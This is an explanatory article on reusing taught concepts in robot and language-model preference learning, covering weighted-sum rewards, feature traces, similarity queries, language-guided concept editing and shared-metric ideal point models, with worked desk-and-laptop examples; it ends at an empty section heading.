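# Reusing taught concepts across tasks and users in preference learning

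## Concepts, weights and three kinds of reuse

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their choices, corrections or demonstrations. A standard example is a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop, with no written rule for how much room to leave. The owner pushes the arm aside when the mug comes too close, or chooses between two possible paths, and software fits a formula to these reactions. This teaching takes the owner time, and some of it looks reusable. "Too close to the laptop" should mean much the same when the robot wipes the desk tomorrow, or when a colleague borrows the robot next week. Research on concept reuse examines when a concept learned from one person or task can serve another, so that the robot has to relearn only how much the concept matters.

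### Reward as a weighted sum

The formula that the robot fits is a reward function. It gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour that the person would like better. Its commonest form is a weighted sum. For a user u and a path ξ,

rᵤ(ξ) = wᵤ · φ(ξ) = wᵤ₁φ₁(ξ) + wᵤ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Each φ is a concept, which engineers usually call a "feature". It is a function that scores how strongly a path shows some property, such as closeness to the laptop. Each w is a weight, a number for how much this user cares about the property and in which direction. Only the weights carry the subscript u. The concepts are the same for all users, which is why they can be reused.

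Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form to recover a reward from demonstrations. In their example, a highway driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive well but did not believe they could state the weights. According to *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), engineers in later robotics work coded the concepts by hand and kept them fixed, so people's answers changed only the weights. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still use the form in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where they simulate an arm carrying a coffee cup and score its paths on distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and how upright the cup stays. For language models, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in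 *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the same sum over a prompt and a reply. They interpret each concept as a criterion and its weight as how much a particular rater values it.

A weighted sum can express many kinds of preference because the concepts can have any shape. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, define the laptop concept as max{0.3 − d, 0}, where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop. Beyond 30 centimetres the score is zero, so the concept no longer affects where the robot moves. Some preferences are still hard to express this way. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but does not otherwise care about the bounciness, colour or size of balls.

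### From choices to weights

To learn weights from choices, the robot needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to turn match results into ratings of players:

Pr(u prefers Q to P) = σ(rᵤ(Q) − rᵤ(P)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns a gap in reward into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

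Suppose a robot carrying coffee scores each path from 0 to 1 on two concepts, closeness to the laptop and path length. Path P cuts straight across the desk, with closeness 0.9 and length 0.2. Path Q goes round, with closeness 0.1 and length 0.6. User A has weights (−3, −1), so A's reward is −2.9 for P and −0.9 for Q. The gap is 2, so A prefers Q with probability 0.88. User B is in more of a hurry and has weights (−0.5, −2). B's reward is −0.85 for P and −1.25 for Q, so B prefers P with probability 0.60. A and B agree on the scores and differ only in their weights, so a robot that already has the two concepts needs only two new numbers to serve B. If it averaged their weights instead, it would predict that each user prefers Q with probability 0.69, and it would take B's coffee the long way round.

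Learning reverses the calculation: the software looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. One pair of paths is not enough to determine them. Weights of (−2.5, 0) also give A a 0.88 preference for Q, so the robot has to show A other pairs that trade closeness against length at different rates. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently a person chooses. Doubling both of A's weights raises 0.88 to 0.98, which describes a more consistent person with the same priorities. A weight can be interpreted only alongside the scale of its concept, since halving all the closeness scores and doubling their weight leaves the reward unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore normalise each concept before they fit weights to it.

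### A user whom the concept does not fit

User C objects only to a mug directly above the keyboard and doesn't mind one elsewhere near the laptop. Suppose A's concept measures horizontal distance from the laptop's hinge. Path P runs just behind the raised screen. A third path, R, is as long as P and passes just as close to the hinge, but on the other side, over the keys. Let C's weight on "over the keyboard" be −4.

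| Path | Closeness | Length | Over the keyboard | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | −2.9 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.25 | 0 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | −2.9 | −0.85 | −4 |

C prefers P to R with probability 0.98. A robot that has only A's two concepts predicts 0.50 whatever weights it uses, because P and R have identical scores on both concepts.

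The error also affects other predictions. C picks Q over R 98 times in 100 and has no preference between Q and P, but any weights must give Q the same probability of being chosen in both pairs. If the robot has seen C choose only between Q and R, it will fit those choices well but also avoid P, making a detour that C never wanted. If it has seen both pairs equally often, its best fit is a probability of 0.74 for each, which implies that C is slightly careless and moderately dislikes laptops.

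Both outcomes appear in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). In their example, a person keeps pushing the robot's arm down to keep cups near the table, but the robot has no concept of height above the table and takes the pushes as evidence about something else. Their remedy is to have the robot estimate how well each of its available rewards explains the person's input, and to treat a poor fit for all of them as a sign that a concept is missing. They concede that a missing concept can still be mistaken for noise in the person's behaviour, especially when the robot has a rich set of rewards to choose from, and that only much more input will then reveal it.

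Choosing questions cleverly does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Merker and colleagues have the robot pick the comparison whose answer should reveal the most about the weights, and they note that comparing two paths with the same values for the features in question yields no information. By that rule, comparing P with R is worthless for a robot with A's concepts, even though it is the only comparison that would have shown what C cares about.

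### Weight and definition

A concept's definition determines which cases show the concept and how strongly. Its weight determines how much a person cares about it. A weight can scale the scores up or down or reverse their sign, but it cannot distinguish two cases that the definition scores the same. *Concept Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a young child who thinks that the taller of two glasses holds more juice, while an adult knows that the volumes are equal. The child and the adult may care equally about fair shares and still disagree about how to pour the juice.

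Adults also differ about whether the distance a robot should keep varies with the situation or stays fixed. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), seven participants wanted the robot's hand to keep farther from a stove the hotter it was, while another wanted it at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on. Six wanted a utensil's distance from a person to depend on its sharpness, while one described a personal zone that no utensil should enter. These are remarks from a few individuals, and showing whether whole groups differ systematically would take a different kind of evidence.

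A learner that gets a concept wrong can go on to infer the wrong values. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. She could reach the bakery only by going through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows every route concludes that she prefers it. The researchers built small mazes on this pattern. For a simulated walker who reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, a method that inferred only rewards confidently inferred the wrong preference, while a method that also inferred which shortcuts the walker understood got it right. When 100 people saw the same routes, their judgements were much closer to the second method's. The mazes are toy examples, and Alice's ignorance of a door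 is not quite C's case, but the same mechanism applies. If the learner holds a wrong concept fixed, it can only absorb the error by changing the weights it infers.

Whether a user needs new weights or a new definition depends on which concepts are already in the robot's list. If the list had included "over the keyboard" from the start, C would have been one more user with unusual weights. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, account for this in their measure of how well a robot's concepts match a person's. The match is good if some weighted mixture of the robot's scores reproduces the person's scores, but the measure penalizes each extra concept because irrelevant concepts pick up accidental correlations. Barreto and colleagues warn that a long list can also turn the shared model into a separate model for each rater. The choice of concepts makes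 it hard to interpret a driving study mentioned in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, where preference learning produced similar reward functions for the participants. They may have wanted similar driving, or the fixed list of concepts may have been too coarse to tell them apart.

### Three kinds of reuse

In their 2024 survey, Bobu and colleagues extend their account from one person and one task to several of each, and allow that people may use different representations. For the desk, this gives three cases that need separate treatment.

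**The same person in a new task.** A used a mug of coffee to teach the robot what counts as close to a laptop, and the robot now has to wipe the desk. A's definition of closeness should carry over, and the weight may too, although a dry cloth is less likely to damage a laptop than coffee is. Errors would come mostly from perception and changed circumstances. For example, if the laptop has moved or its lid is shut, the learned function can give scores that A would no longer agree with.

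**A new person with new weights.** This is B. The robot keeps its concepts and fits only the weights. Barreto and colleagues distinguish generalising to unseen users from the easier task of predicting new choices by people whose feedback is already in the data. With the concepts frozen, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression. In their experiments with simulated users, 30 ranked pairs were enough to fit a new user well.

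**A new person may define the concept differently**, as C does. More comparisons and better-fitted weights don't help in this case. Someone has to revise the concept or add a new one.

The same cases arise with text. Suppose "condescending tone" is a concept used to score a chatbot's replies. One reader may strongly dislike it while another barely minds it, which is a difference in weight. Readers can also disagree about what counts as condescending. If a reply politely explains an elementary term that nobody asked about, one reader may find it clearly condescending, while another reserves the word for replies that belittle the question and scores this one zero. Even if the two dislike condescension equally, a system that learned the concept from the first reader will misjudge replies for the second. Applying one reader's concept from homework help to medical advice, for that same reader,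 is reuse in a new task.

Reusing a concept can greatly reduce how much a robot has to learn. In their 2022 laptop experiments, Bobu and colleagues represent each concept by a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, which has several thousand adjustable numbers, whereas the concept's weight is a single number. They also explain why demonstrating a whole task is a slow way to teach a concept. A person who steers the cup around the laptop once might be avoiding the laptop, keeping the cup upright or simply choosing a curved path because they like it. A robot that has already learned the laptop concept, for instance from guided movements that start above the laptop and lead away from it, can often tell which explanation is right from that one demonstration. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations that suffices grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of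 concepts, so fewer suffice when the list of concepts is short, provided it contains the right ones.

However, reusing concepts can also reduce accuracy, which is called negative transfer. Abbeel and Ng also consider a person whose true reward is a weighted sum of the known concepts plus a remainder that the concepts miss. The learned behaviour can then fall short of the person's own in proportion to the remainder's largest value. The remainder is zero for A and B, but for C, given the scores in the table, no weights can bring its largest value below 2, which is half the difference in score between a path that C is happy with and one that C cannot stand.

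## Teaching a robot one concept at a time

User C, who minds a mug only when it is above the keyboard, has to teach the robot a new concept. C could score hundreds of arm positions by hand, but this is tedious, and people are poor at giving exact scores. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs only an ordering. The person moves the arm from a position where the concept is strong to one where it is weak, and software works out the scores. FERL then adds the concept to the robot's list, where later rewards can use it.

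### From one movement to hundreds of comparisons

To teach a robot what being close to a laptop means, a person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records a series of states along the way, which Bobu and colleagues call a feature trace. Each state lists the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects. The person gives no scores and only has to keep the concept from getting stronger, at least roughly, during the movement.

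A trace of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair the earlier state should score at least as high as the later one. Traces averaged 31 states in the 2022 experiments by Bobu and colleagues, which extended the method. A trace of that length gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs, and ten give 4,650. The pairs within a trace are far from independent, since the 30 orderings between neighbouring states imply all 465. Repeating one movement ten times therefore teaches the robot hardly more than making it once. Moving away from the laptop in different directions and from different heights helps much more.

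A small neural network φ turns each state into a score. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, FERL assumes that

Pr(s shows the concept more strongly than s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to the strength of a concept in two states instead of the reward of two paths. Training adjusts the network to minimise

L = −Σ log σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)) − λ Σ [log σ(φ(a) − φ(b)) + log σ(φ(b) − φ(a))]

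The first sum covers the ordered pairs within each trace. A pair adds 0.69 to the total if the network scores both states equally, 0.13 if it scores the earlier state 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores the earlier state 2 lower.

The second sum makes scores comparable across traces. Without it, the scores could fall from 9 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 0 along another, each in the correct order, even though both traces began above the laptop. FERL therefore pairs the starting states of different traces, and likewise their final states. For each such pair, a and b, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Ten traces give 90 of these pairs, and λ sets their weight in the loss. If a trace has to start where the concept is only half present, the person can indicate this with a percentage.

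The robot asks for traces when its known concepts explain a correction poorly, which it judges by whether the person pushed much harder than necessary to change those concepts in the same way. Once the network has learned the new concept, the robot gives it a weight of zero and returns to the unexplained push. It totals the concept's scores along its planned path and along the path the push implies, then changes the weight in proportion to the difference. For example, if the push lowers total closeness from 12 to 4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to −0.8. The 2022 version can also start with no concepts. The person then teaches every concept with traces and demonstrates the whole task a few times to set the weights.

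### What experts and novices could teach

Bobu and colleagues first had someone who knew the algorithm teach six concepts on a real arm with seven joints. They checked the learned scores at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The robot learned height above the table and closeness to the laptop well from only four traces each. After ten traces, it had learned only the rough shape of a more complicated concept, which penalised being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them.

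They then compared FERL with a network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations of the whole task. In three tests the robot knew two concepts and lacked a third. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, although each demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace. When the robot started with no concepts, the network caught up with FERL on a reward based only on height above the table, but stayed behind on rewards with two or three concepts. The paths that the two methods produced differed significantly over the two harder tasks, but not over all three together.

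The 12 novices had worse conditions because the pandemic forced them to drag a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one. Eleven were men, all were between 18 and 30, and all had a technical background. After practising on another concept, each person gave ten traces for height above the table, ten for closeness to the laptop and ten for a personal space that reaches further in front of someone than to the side. The concepts they taught were much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference, and the researchers do not claim that the two groups teach equally well.

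When the robot lacked only one concept, a novice's version of it still led to a better reward than an expert's demonstrations did, but when the whole reward had to be built from novices' concepts, FERL had no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues blame the difficulty of drawing three-dimensional movements with a mouse, and point out that the competing method had expert data from the real arm. Both points are fair, but they leave no positive result for a novice who has to teach every concept, which is the hardest case for a robot in a new home.

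This experiment passed concepts from one person to another in a limited sense. Novices taught the concepts, and an expert's corrections or demonstrations set the weights. But the researchers told the novices what to teach and scored their teaching against a fixed formula, so the novices and the expert could not differ over what "close" meant.

Because of the instructions, the novices also didn't have to work out what they objected to, as a user at home must. Someone who pushes the arm away may not know whether they dislike its speed, its closeness or the tilt of the cup. Bobu and colleagues note that comfort may be too abstract for people to know how to teach, and they expect concepts with a sudden cut-off, such as a forbidden zone, to be awkward to trace. With similarity queries, people say which behaviours look alike and don't have to isolate a concept.

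### Fewer labels for a robot that has to see

FERL receives the coordinates of every object, but a robot in a kitchen has to work from its camera, often with one object half hidden behind another. Learning a spatial concept directly from camera images can take tens of thousands of labelled examples. In 2022, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues reduced this to a few hundred in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*. Their method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, uses a simulator, which has the exact position and size of everything in the scene.

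To teach "near", a person labels simulated scenes as 1 (near) or 0 (not near). A small network learns the concept from the positions, orientations and sizes of the objects, which is easy because the input contains few numbers. That network then labels 80,000 more scenes. A second network learns to predict these labels from point clouds, the sets of surface points that a depth camera records. The robot uses this second network in the real world, where it no longer has exact coordinates.

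The researchers tried nine spatial concepts, including near, above, upright and in front of. In most cases, 500 labels were enough to classify at least 80% of test scenes correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A network that learned directly from labelled point clouds reached about 70% on three concepts and did no better than chance on the other six, which depend on which way an object faces. This gap remained when both methods learned from the same examples, though better-chosen questions might have accounted for part of it.

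The choice of questions still matters, because random scenes rarely show what the person wants to teach. For seven of the nine concepts, random scenes averaged about eight positive examples per hundred negative ones. The method therefore mixes random scenes with scenes that are hardest for the small network to classify and with variations on positive examples already found. The person also answers a few general questions, such as whether object size matters, and the method drops the inputs that the answers rule out. This sped up learning for all nine concepts.

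When the teacher arranged the scenes instead of only labelling them, 200 examples were enough. But an expert took ten minutes to arrange 100 scenes and two minutes to label 100, so the 200 arrangements would take 20 minutes and the 500 labels would take 10.

Formulas, rather than people, supplied the labels in these experiments, and the method mostly tolerated random errors in up to 10% of them. Bobu and colleagues caution that people may not make mistakes at random. For example, a teacher with an unusual idea of "near" would give consistent labels, and the method would apply that idea to all 80,000 scenes.

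The researchers reused the taught concepts to place objects. A user chose a concept and an object, and the software searched for the position with the highest score, for instance to put a mug near a can. For most concepts, more than half of the positions found in simulation satisfied the concept's true definition. The researchers also ran the search for a real Franka arm. They report that it found positions for objects the networks had never seen, but they describe this test only qualitatively.

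### Does an old concept shorten a new lesson?

In those placements the concept is the whole goal, so they can't show whether a concept from one task makes the next task quicker to teach. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had already tested that question with a humanoid robot called Simon in *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration* (2011). Five people showed Simon how to tidy a table, with eight demonstrations for each of five tasks. The first two tasks were to put markers on the shelf and to put green tea bags on the right side of the table.

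The software used the positions, shapes and colours in these demonstrations to find the range of values the examples had in common. It stored each range as a concept, with a score for how typical a given case is. This produced "green", "on the shelf" and "right side of the table". It also produced "left side of the table", which nobody had set out to teach. The teachers had picked up tea bags from the left to make the move to the right obvious.

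Both "on the shelf" and "left side of the table" were useful in a later task of moving objects from one to the other. The shelf is a rectangle, so the software needs at least four examples to learn its outline from scratch. If the concept is already stored, one example inside the outline is enough. When all the teachers' demonstrations were combined, learning without the old concepts caught up with learning that used them after about 17 examples.

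Reusing old concepts made little difference to the final result. The learned goal fitted 75% of the demonstrations of this task with them and 72.5% without. In each of the three later tasks, the difference was a single demonstration out of about 40. Some stored concepts, such as "any colour" and "anywhere on the table", were useless because they fitted almost everything. Chao and colleagues saw that these would become a problem as the list grew, and wanted a way to prune them.

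They also report that different teachers produced similar concepts. This is encouraging for reusing concepts between people, but all five teachers had the same instructions, and people are unlikely to disagree much about what "the left side of the table" means.

### Concepts from different people

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, 15 drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated drives without being told what to teach. The software used each person's comparisons to fit one extra concept, which it added to four that engineers had written by hand: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. On a separate set of 75 pairs, the extra concept made predictions more accurate for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written concepts already predicted best.

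Most of the learned concepts reflected some mixture of speed, heading and collision avoidance. The design made this result likely, because the network's only inputs were the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. The result is therefore weak evidence that drivers share these concepts.

The differences between drivers are more informative. For one driver, the learned score peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, whereas the hand-written heading concept is a gentle curve. Matching this driver's choices therefore required changing the concept's definition, not just its weight. The researchers left learning one universal concept from everyone's data to future work, and they did not test whether one driver's concept would help predict another's choices. Such a concept would also be harder to reuse than one taught with traces,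 because it combines several properties into a single score.

In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025), a person interrupts the robot when it does something wrong during a household task. The robot then infers a concept that explains the failure and uses it to correct its behaviour. In an experiment with 48 participants, this robot performed better than one without such concepts and also did better on measures of workload, usability and trust.

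*Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024) sets out an earlier plan for the method and explains where the guesses would come from. One group of people interrupts the robot and labels the reasons. A network learns to predict these reasons from the movements of the robot and the objects and from the timing of the interruption, and then predicts reasons for new people. In a pilot with 13 participants, the reasons concerned an object's orientation, its position relative to other objects and the robot's speed. Many participants interrupted only after the robot had failed beyond repair, which makes the timing a less precise clue than the researchers had hoped.

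This design does reuse one group's teaching for other people, but Hedlund-Botti and colleagues state that it assumes people who interrupt in the same state do so for the same reason. Users A and C are a counterexample, since both would stop a mug over the keyboard, A because it is close to the laptop and C because it is above the keys. People also disagreed in the pilot, where not every participant objected to collisions that the researchers had intended as failures. The 2025 comparison with a robot that learned no concepts shows that the guesses were useful overall, but it doesn't measure how often the assumption fails.

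### Editing concepts with language

A sentence such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" identifies a concept without any traces or labels. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) describes FLEX, a method that uses a language model to turn such corrections into changes to the robot's list of concepts. FLEX can add, generalise or remove concepts. For the coffee example, it adds distance from the laptop, generalises this to distance from all electronic devices, and removes an irrelevant concept about a bowl. The language model writes the code that computes each new concept, and the robot learns the weights from demonstrations. Generalising changes which objects a concept covers, whereas calibrated features adjust how strongly a concept applies in a given situation.

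The researchers scored each method's behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. In seven simple navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add concepts scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long initial list scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list gave erratic results, from 0.64 to 0.99. In simulated arm tasks with five corrections in a row, FLEX did well after one or two corrections and kept doing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant concepts. The pruning that Chao and colleagues wanted in 2011 therefore seems to matter for accuracy as well as tidiness.

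Twelve people then typed corrections in their own words while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above both single-operation methods at interpreting their corrections. The researchers also combined these corrections with an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

Teaching a concept with a sentence is easy, but the language model has to fill in whatever the sentence leaves out. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" does not specify how near is too near. The prompt for the arm tasks includes sample code in which closeness to an object starts to count at a default distance of 0.4, and a user who wants a different margin has to know to ask for it. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. A user who says "keep the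 coffee away from my laptop" and means only the keys could easily end up with a robot that avoids the whole laptop. The study could not test this, because the researchers had assigned every participant a preference to convey, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

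## Learning how people see behaviour, apart from what they want

A person who can't say what bothers them about a robot's path may still be able to tell which of three paths look alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a teaching method on this ability, called Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL). The robot first uses many people's similarity judgements to learn a representation, a short list of numbers describing each path. It then uses this representation to learn each user's reward from ordinary preference comparisons.

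This approach assumes that what people want changes more often than what they notice. Someone may want a favourite mug carried low over the table so that it survives a slip, but high on a day when steam from dinner confuses the robot's sensors. Height matters on both days. Preference comparisons from a user who doesn't care about height would teach the robot to ignore it, but that user's similarity judgements should still reflect it.

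### From similar paths to a representation

The robot shows three paths and the person picks the two most similar. Bobu and colleagues chose this format because people are better at relative judgements than at deciding whether two things count as similar. A neural network φ turns each path into six numbers, and the distance between two paths is

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

If the person picks paths a and b and leaves out n, that answer adds the following triplet loss to the total that training minimises:

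L = max(d(a, b) − d(a, n) + α, 0) + max(d(b, a) − d(b, n) + α, 0)

There are two terms because neither a nor b is a fixed point of reference. A term is zero when n is farther away than the chosen partner by at least the margin α. Suppose α is 1 and the distances are 1 between a and b, 4 between a and n, and 1.5 between b and n. The first term is zero and the second is 0.5, so training moves b closer to a or farther from n.

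The six numbers need not match any concept a person could name. Rotating all the points together leaves every distance unchanged, so a single number may mix height with closeness to the laptop. For each user, the robot therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit another neural network that turns the six numbers into a reward. This is more flexible than one weight per concept, but the robot must learn thousands of parameters for each person.

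### What the simulations found

Bobu and colleagues simulated a small grid with a laptop and two obstacles, and a tabletop with a seven-jointed arm. In the arm simulation, a path consisted of 21 states with 97 numbers each, or 2,037 in all. The simulated people cared about only four concepts, which the robot had to find in these raw numbers: height above the table, how upright the cup stayed, distance from the laptop and distance from a person.

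The researchers compared SIRL with networks that had learned from the same number of preference comparisons, made either by one simulated user who weighed the four concepts equally or by 10 or 50 users with different weights. They also compared it with a network that learned without human input, by compressing and reconstructing paths, and with one that started with random settings. They tested how well each representation predicted the true concepts and how well it supported learning 20 new rewards, using between 10 and 190 comparisons for each.

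With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL scored highest on both tests in both worlds. In the arm world, with only 100 answers, it predicted preferences no better than chance unless it had first learned to reconstruct paths.

More surprisingly, the random network often did better than the networks pretrained on preferences. All of these networks kept adjusting to the new user's comparisons, so starting from random weights amounts to learning that user from scratch. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks had learned accidental correlates of the earlier users' rewards, which then made the new user's preferences harder to learn, a problem known as negative transfer. Adding users didn't reliably help, because the total number of comparisons stayed fixed. With 1,000 comparisons, for example, each of 50 users supplied only 20. In the grid world, the representation learned from 50 users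 predicted the true concepts worse than the random one did.

The simulated people were ideal teachers for SIRL because they calculated all four concepts exactly and picked the two paths with the closest values, which nobody watching a robot arm can do.

### Ten people and two concepts

For the user study, the researchers reduced the arm world to two concepts, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries. The researchers then assigned each person a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that made it safer to stay high above the table, and collected 100 preference comparisons from each. The robot learned one representation from all 1,000 similarity answers. It then fitted each person's reward to 70 of their comparisons and predicted the other 30.

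The shared representation was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two concepts, and the rewards built on it were more accurate (p = 0.025). The researchers also repeated the training ten times, each time leaving out one person's similarity answers. Accuracy for the person left out was almost the same, and still better than with a random representation (p = 0.043). The other nine people's answers therefore helped a user whose own similarity answers were not used to train the representation.

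These gains were much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found that two paths looked alike from one angle and different from another. Some also struggled when one pair of paths matched in height and another in distance from the laptop, because they had to decide which match mattered more. A person's current preference could easily influence that decision, and Bobu and colleagues accept that answers to similarity queries may depend partly on what people want.

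The researchers had also told everyone, including the tenth person, which two concepts mattered, and they write that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representations. The study therefore shows that answers can be pooled across people who have the same concepts in mind, but it doesn't test whether this works for someone who has different ones.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) removes the need for similarity queries. Users customise a robot by browsing about 100 possible behaviours and exploring those that seem relevant. Training with a symmetric triplet loss places the behaviours a user explored close together and away from those the user passed over. This takes no extra effort from users, but people tend to explore what they are looking for, so the data mix perception with preference even more than similarity judgements do.

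### A shared metric with individual ideal points

SIRL's experiments give no general rule for how many answers a shared representation needs. A simpler model, the ideal point model, allows an exact count. Each option is a point with d known coordinates, and each user k has an ideal point uₖ in the same space. The user prefers whichever option is closer to it, according to the distance

‖x − u‖_M = √((x − u)ᵀ M (x − u))

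The metric M is a symmetric d × d table of numbers. The numbers on its diagonal set how much each coordinate counts, and the others let coordinates interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, showed how to learn the metric and the ideal point together for a single user. Their example is a shopper who likes one material in a $50 shoe but might prefer another if the price were $200. Straight-line distance can't express this because it treats price and material separately.

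Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, extended the model to many users who share the metric but have their own ideal points. The metric stands for how people perceive the differences between options, and the ideal point for what each person wants. Subtracting one squared distance from another gives

‖xᵢ − uₖ‖²_M − ‖xⱼ − uₖ‖²_M = xᵢᵀMxᵢ − xⱼᵀMxⱼ + vₖᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ), where vₖ = −2Muₖ

The user prefers option i when this is negative. Only the last term depends on the user, and it is a weighted sum of the coordinates with personal weights vₖ. The model therefore adds a shared curved term to the weighted sum, so it can represent someone who prefers a path of medium height to a high or low one.

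The expression is also linear in the unknowns M and vₖ, so learning them resembles solving simultaneous equations and requires at least as many answers as unknowns. A symmetric metric has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, and each user's ideal point adds d more. With d = 10, the metric has 55 unknowns and each ideal point has 10.

| Users sharing a metric | Answers needed in total | Average per user |
|---|---|---|
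| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 105 | 21 |
| 10 | 155 | 15.5 |
| 55 | 605 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,055 | 10.55 |

A hundred users with separate metrics would need 6,500 answers in total. K users who share a metric need an average of d + d(d + 1)/(2K) answers each. This average grows in proportion to d² for a single user, but only in proportion to d once the number of users is at least proportional to d. Canal and colleagues prove that this many answers are necessary, and that they are sufficient if the comparisons are well chosen and there are enough different options to compare (at least 66 when d = 10).

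The counts apply when users report exactly how much closer one option is than another. Ordinary choices contain errors and show only which option is closer, so people need to answer more questions, but sharing still helps. For n answers in total, Canal and colleagues prove that the learned model's expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to √((d² + Kd)/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about four times as many answers. If only r combinations of the coordinates affect people's choices, the number of answers needed from each user can fall further, to order r.

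Canal and colleagues tested the model on data from 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours. Each colour had coordinates for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow, taken from a standard colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different. Straight-line distance predicted people's choices markedly worse than a learned metric, in which lightness counted most. The researchers conclude that preferences are not uniform in this space even though perception is. A metric learned from choices is therefore harder to interpret as a measure of how people see, because it reflects which differences matter for choosing, and similarity judgements may emphasise others.

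With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, the shared metric predicted slightly better than separate ones, but with many comparisons the separate metrics were more accurate. A metric for three coordinates has only six unknowns, so each person soon supplies enough answers to learn it. The result also suggests that the 48 people didn't share exactly the same metric.

### When each person answers only a few questions

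Modern representations of text or images can have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and few users will answer that many questions. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that adding users can't, in general, make up for asking each one too few questions. If the representation has d coordinates and each user answers d questions or fewer, the answers fit every possible metric equally well, even with infinitely many users. The proof requires that the differences between options have no special alignments, which is true of almost any set of points.

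This is because each new user brings a new unknown ideal point. Suppose d = 10 and someone proposes a completely wrong metric. A user's ten answers give ten equations, and we can always adjust the ten coordinates of that user's ideal point to satisfy them. So a million users who answer ten questions each provide no information about the metric, whereas 55 users who answer eleven well-chosen questions each can determine it completely. The proof allows users to report exact differences in distance. Choices between two options contain less information, so they can't do better.

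Short questionnaires can work if the options have more structure. If some paths differ only in height, they lie along a line in the space of coordinates. On that line, the metric and a user's ideal point each have one unknown, so two exact answers can determine both. The user's real ideal point needn't be on the line, since some point on it would lead to the same choices, as Wang and colleagues prove. Other users can compare options along other lines, and software combines the results into the full metric. When d = 10, this takes at least 55 lines. For example, a different coordinate could vary along each of ten lines, and a different pair of coordinates could vary together along each of the other 45 to reveal how they interact. The same approach works for larger groups of options that vary in r directions, and needs r + 1 answers per user.

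Wang and colleagues tried this on simulated users whose choices contained errors. With ten coordinates and options on 80 lines, two answers per user gave a good estimate of the metric when there were enough users. The estimate was worse the farther the options were from the lines. Wang and colleagues didn't test the method on real people or real representations.

Even when this works, it recovers only the shared metric and may leave a particular user's ideal point unknown. To locate a new user's ideal point, the system still needs a number of answers roughly proportional to d, even if it knows the metric perfectly.

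### A representation learned without anyone's judgement

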